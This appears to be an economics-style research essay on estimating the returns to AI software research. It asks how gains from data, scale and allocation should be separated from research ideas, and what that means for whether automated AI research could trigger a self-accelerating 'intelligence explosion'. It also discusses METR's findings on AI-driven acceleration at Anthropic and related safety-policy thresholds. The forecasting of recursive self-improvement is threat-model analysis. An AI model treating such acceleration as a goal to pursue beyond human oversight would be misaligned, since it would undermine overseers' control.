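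Under the cost rule, nearly everything in AI would count as an input, including filters, because companies pay the researchers who develop them. Denison's rule is more useful here. Applying it is close to asking whether more researchers would produce more of the gain.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In both fields, the residual includes improvements in inputs that the basic count misses, as well as gains that need no new knowledge. Denison listed better allocation of resources and economies of scale as sources of productivity growth separate from advances in knowledge. Developers who adopted the Chinchilla rule gained from better allocation, although researchers had to discover the rule. The transformer's growing advantage resembles an economy of scale.

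Text quality is harder to measure than labor quality. Economists can weight different types of labor by their wages, but most web pages have no market price. Researchers usually judge text by how much it improves a model, which is also the gain they want to explain. If they define a dataset's quality as the compute it saves, quality will explain the whole saving by definition. Denison accused Jorgenson and Griliches of a similar mistake, in which every advance that made labor or capital more productive would count as more labor or capital. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that they had counted only changes in the quantities of each type of labor and capital, weighted by relative prices.

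The comparison also fails because AI researchers produce part of the improvement in data. Workers mostly get their schooling outside the research departments whose output economists want to measure. A filtered dataset is more like a machine with a better design, because its raw material may be the same web pages as before and the improvement comes from the method of selecting them. Subtracting all gains from better data would therefore remove some of the research progress one is trying to measure.

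Suppose the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 10, with 4× from better text and 2.5× from a better recipe. Half of the data gain, on a log scale, comes from a new filter and half from purchased examples, so each contributes 2×. The gain from research then depends on how one treats the data:

| Treatment of the data gain | Gain credited to research | Log share of the total |
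|---|---|---|
| Count all of it as research | 10× | 100% |
| Count only the filter | 5× | 70% |
| Subtract all of it | 2.5× | 40% |

Whether to subtract gains from data when estimating the contribution of research ideas depends on the measurement. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, and their experiment left out expert-written and synthetic data. Their runs were also too short to exhaust even the smallest dataset. Most of the 12.0× gain from data therefore probably came from better methods of extracting and selecting text, which researchers developed and other developers can reuse. Subtracting that gain as if companies had bought it would be a mistake. It would be more reasonable to subtract gains from expert-written examples.

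## How does the split change the inferred returns to researchers?

The usual estimate of r, the returns to research, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so counting gains that did not come from research inflates r proportionally. Suppose efficiency triples every year while research effort grows by about 73%. If all of the gain came from research, r is 2.0. If only better model recipes count as research, and they account for a third of the gain, r is about 0.7, too low for automated research to keep speeding itself up. But the measure of effort has to change as well, because it usually leaves out many of the people and much of the money that go into better data.

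### The model behind r

Most estimates use a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives it in this form:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, E is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The left side is g_A, the growth rate of A. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work at once. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling the effort only doubles the growth rate. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that the same effort produces.

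Now suppose that efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_E. The left side is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. E^λ grows at a rate of λ × g_E, while A^(−β) shrinks at a rate of β × g_A, and the two have to cancel:

λ × g_E = β × g_A

r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

This matches the definition of r as doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort, because cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort when effort grows exponentially.

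To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, then E = cA, where c is a constant, and the model becomes

g_A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows down.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half. If later doublings follow the same pattern, progress keeps slowing down in the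 first case, where r is 0.63, and keeps speeding up in the second, where r is 1.71. When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer if r is 0.7 and 29% shorter if r is 2.

The model depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, but most of the available data are about training. Eth and Davidson guess that training efficiency and runtime efficiency both double about every six months. The model also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

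### Published estimates

The most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes and record how much each one improves the program's play. Epoch AI converted those improvements into equivalent computing time and measured research effort by the number of tests.

For most other kinds of software, researchers know only an average rate of progress over several years. Epoch AI therefore started with a wide range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that one average rate. It measured effort by the number of different authors publishing relevant work.

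In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made two estimates for language models. One measured effort by the number of papers on language processing and deep learning, and the other by the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute.

| Field | What improved | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Playing strength, as computing time | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error of 0.15 |
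| Computer vision | Training compute needed | Publishing authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 (90% interval) |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of practice needed | Publishing authors | 1.6 | Wide enough to include values below 1 |
| Language models | Training compute needed | Published papers | Above 1 | Very wide |
| Language models | Training compute needed | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | Not estimated |

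The paper-based estimate for language models was higher than Ho and Whitfill's estimates for vision and reinforcement learning, but the ranges overlapped heavily. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the whole US economy, so returns in software seem unusually high.

The measures of effort are weak. Many ideas in language models come from other fields, so a count of language papers misses the people who developed them. For example, residual connections, which let information skip layers of a model, came largely from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff leaves out university researchers whose work the company uses. Ho and Whitfill thought academic staff and compute had probably grown more slowly than the companies'. If so, including them would lower g_E and raise r.

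An error in g_A changes the estimate of r by the same proportion. If selection bias has made progress look nine times too fast, as Whitfill's rough comparison suggested it might have, then the estimate of r is also nine times too high.

None of these estimates treats data separately. Forethought explicitly includes better training data, and ways of getting it, in its definition of software. Estimating r this way credits researchers with everything that reduced the compute needed, whoever produced it.

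### Splitting the growth rate

When gains multiply, their growth rates add up. Software progress can therefore be written as

g_A = g_recipe + g_curation + g_purchased + g_allocation + g_scale

where the last term is the growth in efficiency that comes only from using existing methods in larger training runs. Dividing each term by g_E gives its contribution to r.

The following table is illustrative. It assumes a threefold gain each year (g_A = ln 3 ≈ 1.10) and effort that grows at a rate of 0.55. The recipe's share of one third is close to what Patel and Han measured, but the other shares are assumptions.

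| What counts as a return to research | Share of progress added | Total share counted | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recipes | 33% | 33% | 0.7 |
| Curation as well | 42% | 75% | 1.5 |
| Purchased data as well | 10% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Better allocation as well | 5% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Gains from larger runs as well | 10% | 100% | 2.0 |

Counting only recipes as research lowers r by 1.3, and counting curation as well restores about 0.8 of that. With these growth rates, r is above 1 as long as research produced more than half of the progress. If recipes account for a third of the progress, research needs to have produced only a quarter of the remaining gains for r to reach 1. In general, reaching 1 requires research to account for at least 1/r of the progress, where r is the estimate before any correction. For the vision estimate of 1.4, that share is 71%. An estimate that starts below 1, such as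 the 0.96 for OpenAI, stays below 1 under any split.

The result for recipes alone depends on how one divides the overlap between recipes and data. In Patel and Han's experiment, recipes account for between 8% and 48% of the combined gain, depending on which improvement comes first. With the growth rates in the illustration, this gives an r between 0.2 and 0.96. If the comparison started with an LSTM instead of GPT-2, recipes' share would be about 71% and r would be 1.4. The choice of starting model can therefore move the estimate across the threshold even if none of the gain from curation is counted.

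There is a good case for including data curation in r. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that automated researchers could have made many past improvements to training text, those gains belong in an r that describes automated research. Ho and Whitfill similarly suggested that AI systems could check and filter data, write more varied problems and build better practice environments. They thought that if data turned out to explain most software progress, this might make a self-accelerating process less likely but would not rule it out.

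But testing filters takes compute, so the 1.5 in the table is the return to research with its usual supply of compute. The return to adding researchers without adding compute would be lower.

### A one-time gain in a short trend

A one-time correction has a larger effect on r when the period of measurement is short. Better allocation, at 3.7×, makes up only 16% of the log gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023. If developers made the whole correction within three years, and software efficiency tripled in each of those years, the share would be

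ln 3.7/(3 × ln 3) = 40%

Without that gain, efficiency would have grown by about 1.9× a year instead of 3×, and r in the illustration would fall from 2.0 to 1.2. Smaller estimates of the allocation gain have less effect:

| Estimate of the allocation gain | Share of progress, 2012 to 2023 | Share of three years at 3× | r for the three years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7×, published constants | 16% | 40% | 1.2 |
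| 2.4×, refitted constants | 11% | 27% | 1.5 |
| 2×, large models as developers built them | 9% | 21% | 1.6 |

A forecast should leave this gain out, because developers cannot correct the same mistake twice. But if a forecaster removes every one-time gain from the past and adds nothing for future discoveries, r will be too low. Every invention happens only once, and the model already accounts for this through β, which makes each further gain harder to find. Measuring over a longer period is a better solution, because a single correction then has less effect on the average.

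### Gains that come with larger runs

Anson Ho argues that existing models of self-accelerating research omit an important part of this calculation. Some assume that progress depends only on research effort, and others add the compute researchers use for experiments. According to Epoch AI, none explicitly allows for software progress that comes from larger training runs. If part of the gain came from larger runs, r overstates what researchers would achieve if training runs stayed the same size.

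The correction is

g_A = g_fixed + s × g_C

Here g_C is the growth rate of training compute, s is the percentage by which the efficiency gain rises for each 1% more compute, and g_fixed is the progress that would remain if compute stopped growing. Larger runs alone increase the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 63% a year, so s × g_C is about 0.49. Subtracting this from the 1.10 in the illustration leaves a g_fixed of 0.61, and r falls from 2.0 to 1.1. The 10% share for larger runs in the earlier table would then be far too low.

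Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms make a similar comparison using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. The notes give an efficiency gain of 21,400× when compute grows as it did historically and 155× when it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time for efficiency rises from about 7 months to about 13, which would cut r roughly in half. With the revised curves, the gain is 3,360× when compute grows and about 160× when it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The smaller gain is 63% of the larger on a log scale, so r would fall from 2.0 to about 1.3.

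These figures depend on the level at which compute is fixed. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the transformer would have given its full advantage as soon as researchers invented it in 2017. The total gain from 2012 to 2023 would still be 3,360×, so the average rate would not fall, but a gain of 352× would have come in a single year. Better allocation and everything else would account for the remaining 9.6×, or only about 1.5× a year from 2017 to 2023. At the illustration's rate of effort growth, r for those six years would be 0.7. An accurate average of past progress can therefore be a poor guide to a period without another invention as important as the transformer.

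The same problem appears in real estimates for computer vision. Forethought cites two measurements of how quickly training became more efficient. OpenAI found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, while Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The vision estimate of 1.4 uses the faster rate. With the slower rate and the same growth in effort, it would be about 0.8. Measuring at a fixed level of performance leaves out gains that appear only in larger runs, which could explain part of the gap, though the periods and methods also differ.

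The correction for data might go in either direction. Ho suggests that developers could perhaps keep improving software with fixed training compute by building better reinforcement-learning environments, although gains from data might also depend on scale. Strict filtering saves less as models grow and text runs short, so s would be negative for that part of the gain, and measured progress would understate what better filters would have saved at a fixed level of compute.

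### Why scale-dependence can also raise the forecast

The simple conclusion is that progress slows when compute stops growing. Forethought's notes also give a reason to expect more progress than past trends imply. Each new level of compute may make a different set of methods worth using, and some of those sets may offer many more improvements than earlier ones. If training runs reached 10³² FLOP before compute stopped growing, automated researchers might find many improvements that would not have helped at 10²⁷ FLOP.

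Larger runs may also make good methods easier to recognize. At 2026 compute levels, even a badly implemented transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100× instead of the 1,000× of a well-implemented one. At a small scale, a careful researcher might struggle to tell a better architecture from a well-tuned older one. Growth in compute would then help researchers discover methods as well as increase the gains from methods they already know.

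Both arguments can be true. Past growth in compute may have made researchers look more productive than they were, which would lower the estimate of past r. Today's larger runs may also give researchers better opportunities than their predecessors had, which would make past r a less reliable guide to the future. A forecaster can't determine r at the next level of compute from either argument.

Ho gives a separate reason for a higher estimate of r. Earlier work often used a threefold gain each year, while Ho's best guess is about tenfold. In the steady-growth formula, r depends on growth rates, not yearly multipliers, so this change raises r by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, which is less than the several-fold increase Ho expected. In the illustration, r would rise from 2.0 to 4.2. Subtracting the same 0.49 for larger training runs from the new growth rate of ln 10 would reduce r to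 3.3.

That increase is uncertain too. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2× to 50× a year, which gives values of r from 1.3 to 7.1 even if effort growth is known exactly. The tenfold rate also includes post-training, which may have sped up only recently. If so, using that rate with effort figures from earlier years would make r too high. Because compute bottlenecks seemed strong, Ho came to consider a self-accelerating process less likely than before, but not impossible.

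### Counting the people who produce data

The gains and the effort used to estimate r have to cover the same work. If the gains exclude data but the measure of effort still includes data workers, the estimate will be too low. Counting all of the gains from data but not the people and money behind them usually makes it too high.

Suppose that g_E = 0.55 covers only researchers who work on models. Employees who prepare data, outside contractors and spending on data make up another 30% of total effort, weighted by cost, and their effort triples every year. The growth rate of total effort is then

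0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 1.10 = 0.72

There are four ways to combine these figures, but only two of them match:

| Gains counted | Effort counted | r | Do the two sides match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software progress | Model researchers | 2.0 | No: data workers are missing |
| All software progress | Model researchers and data work | 1.5 | Yes |
| Recipes only | Model researchers | 0.7 | Yes |
| Recipes only | Model researchers and data work | 0.5 | No: data gains are missing |

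How much the added effort changes r depends on its growth rate, not its size. Including spending on data would leave r at 2.0 if that spending had grown at the same rate as research staff, and would raise r if it had grown more slowly. Epoch AI's totals for data suppliers do not include this growth rate.

The usual measures do not capture this effort well. A count of papers includes researchers who publish work on data, but not doctors who write training examples. OpenAI's salary and compute budgets leave out payments to outside data suppliers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses company headcounts that mix research staff with other employees and do not count outside contractors separately.

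One could instead treat purchased data as a separate input, like training compute. *My picture of the present in AI* does this, attributing perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms and listing spending more on data separately, alongside larger training runs. Excluding data spending from g_E requires also excluding the resulting gains from g_A. Otherwise, r again includes gains without the effort that produced them.

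Even the matching estimate of 1.5 applies only if all kinds of effort grow together. If AI systems replaced model researchers but could not replace paid specialists, only 70% of the effort would grow with software efficiency. In a simple model where the two kinds of effort can partly replace each other, the figure to compare with 1 would be 0.7 × 1.5, or about 1.1.

### Inputs that grew together

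The same problem is more serious for compute. Let K be the compute that researchers use for experiments and L be research labor. A common assumption is

E = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

where ε is the weight on compute. The growth rate of effort is then ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L. For OpenAI, Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute grew at a rate of 1.3 and labor at 0.85, while software efficiency grew at 1.1.

They estimated ε from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries. Compute's share was 59%, or about 75% after they adjusted for staff outside research and for employees' shares in the company. They set ε to 0.67, roughly the average of the two, which gives the r of 0.96 in the table of published estimates. If compute were fixed, only labor would grow as software improved, so the relevant return would be (1 − ε) × r, or 0.32.

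A different value of ε changes the return to labor a great deal, but the history of growth rates fits just as well:

| Weight on compute, ε | Return to labor alone, 3× progress a year | Return to labor alone, 10× progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only labor matters) | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.67 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 (only compute matters) | 0 | 0 |

The identification problem arises because the record gives only one growth rate for efficiency and one for each input. Many sets of weights on the input growth rates give a weighted sum equal to efficiency growth, and adding data as a third input allows even more. A longer record would not help if compute, staff and data kept growing in the same proportions.

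Companies also have reasons to expand these inputs together. A researcher with more compute can test more ideas, so hiring becomes more worthwhile when the compute budget rises. Better training data may be worth more to a company that is about to train a larger model. Because the growth of each input depends partly on the others, researchers cannot treat it as random variation to measure that input's separate effect.

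Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies' ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other.

If σ is above 1, more labor can make up for fixed compute, and the threshold is still r = 1. If σ is exactly 1, the weighted formula above applies. If σ is below 1, extra labor eventually runs out of useful experiments. Growth would then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

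Two versions of the model produced opposite results. In the version that counted total research compute, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. In the version that counted experiments near the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding labor is useless without more experiments.

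The difference comes from what counts as a unit of compute. A single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more operations per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for labor. But the largest models also grew, so the price of one experiment near their size rose faster than wages. When compute is counted in those experiments, compute and labor look like inputs that have to grow together.

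The data are too limited to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warned that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio had changed. Neither version includes training data as an input. If companies with more compute also bought more training data, the effect of that data could be mistaken for an effect of compute or labor.

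### The acceleration at Anthropic

A sudden change in the growth rate might seem to offer better evidence than a steady trend. The model implies that g_A itself changes at the proportional rate

λ × g_E − β × g_A

If progress is speeding up, this expression is positive, so r is higher than the simple ratio g_A/g_E. But that follows only if E includes everything that changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a trend roughly two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for other models. Over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute when answering. An estimate of r that attributed the faster trend to researchers alone would miss these changes.

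*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's late-2026 study of a more recent acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with results from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4×. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

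These headline findings do not separate better data from other software gains. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets them by dividing progress into training compute and "compute multipliers", improvements that let developers do more with the same compute, with no separate term for data. METR saw figures that might help, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of them, which includes measurements of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot use the headline result to work out how much of the acceleration came from data.

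The missing split also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. As Cotra describes it, the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires progress to be twice as fast as the earlier sustained rate. It also requires AI automation to be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Extra spending on expert examples or practice environments would be one of those other inputs, but an environment that an AI system designed would count as automation, even if both improved the model by the same amount.

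Research compute may also account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Applying that to METR's 80% leaves 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives and does not measure it. The same incentive could apply to data, since faster researchers can design and test more training material.

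AI assistance also makes headcount a worse measure of effort. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall rate of progress would now require AI to speed up research labor by about 10×, and reports that Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12×. If researchers used only the growth in human staff for g_E, they would credit much of the AI systems' work to people and get an r that is too high. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public figures on AI's share of research work, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. These figures would improve the estimate of labor and compute, but the contribution of purchased data would remain unknown because spending on training data is not one of the three categories.
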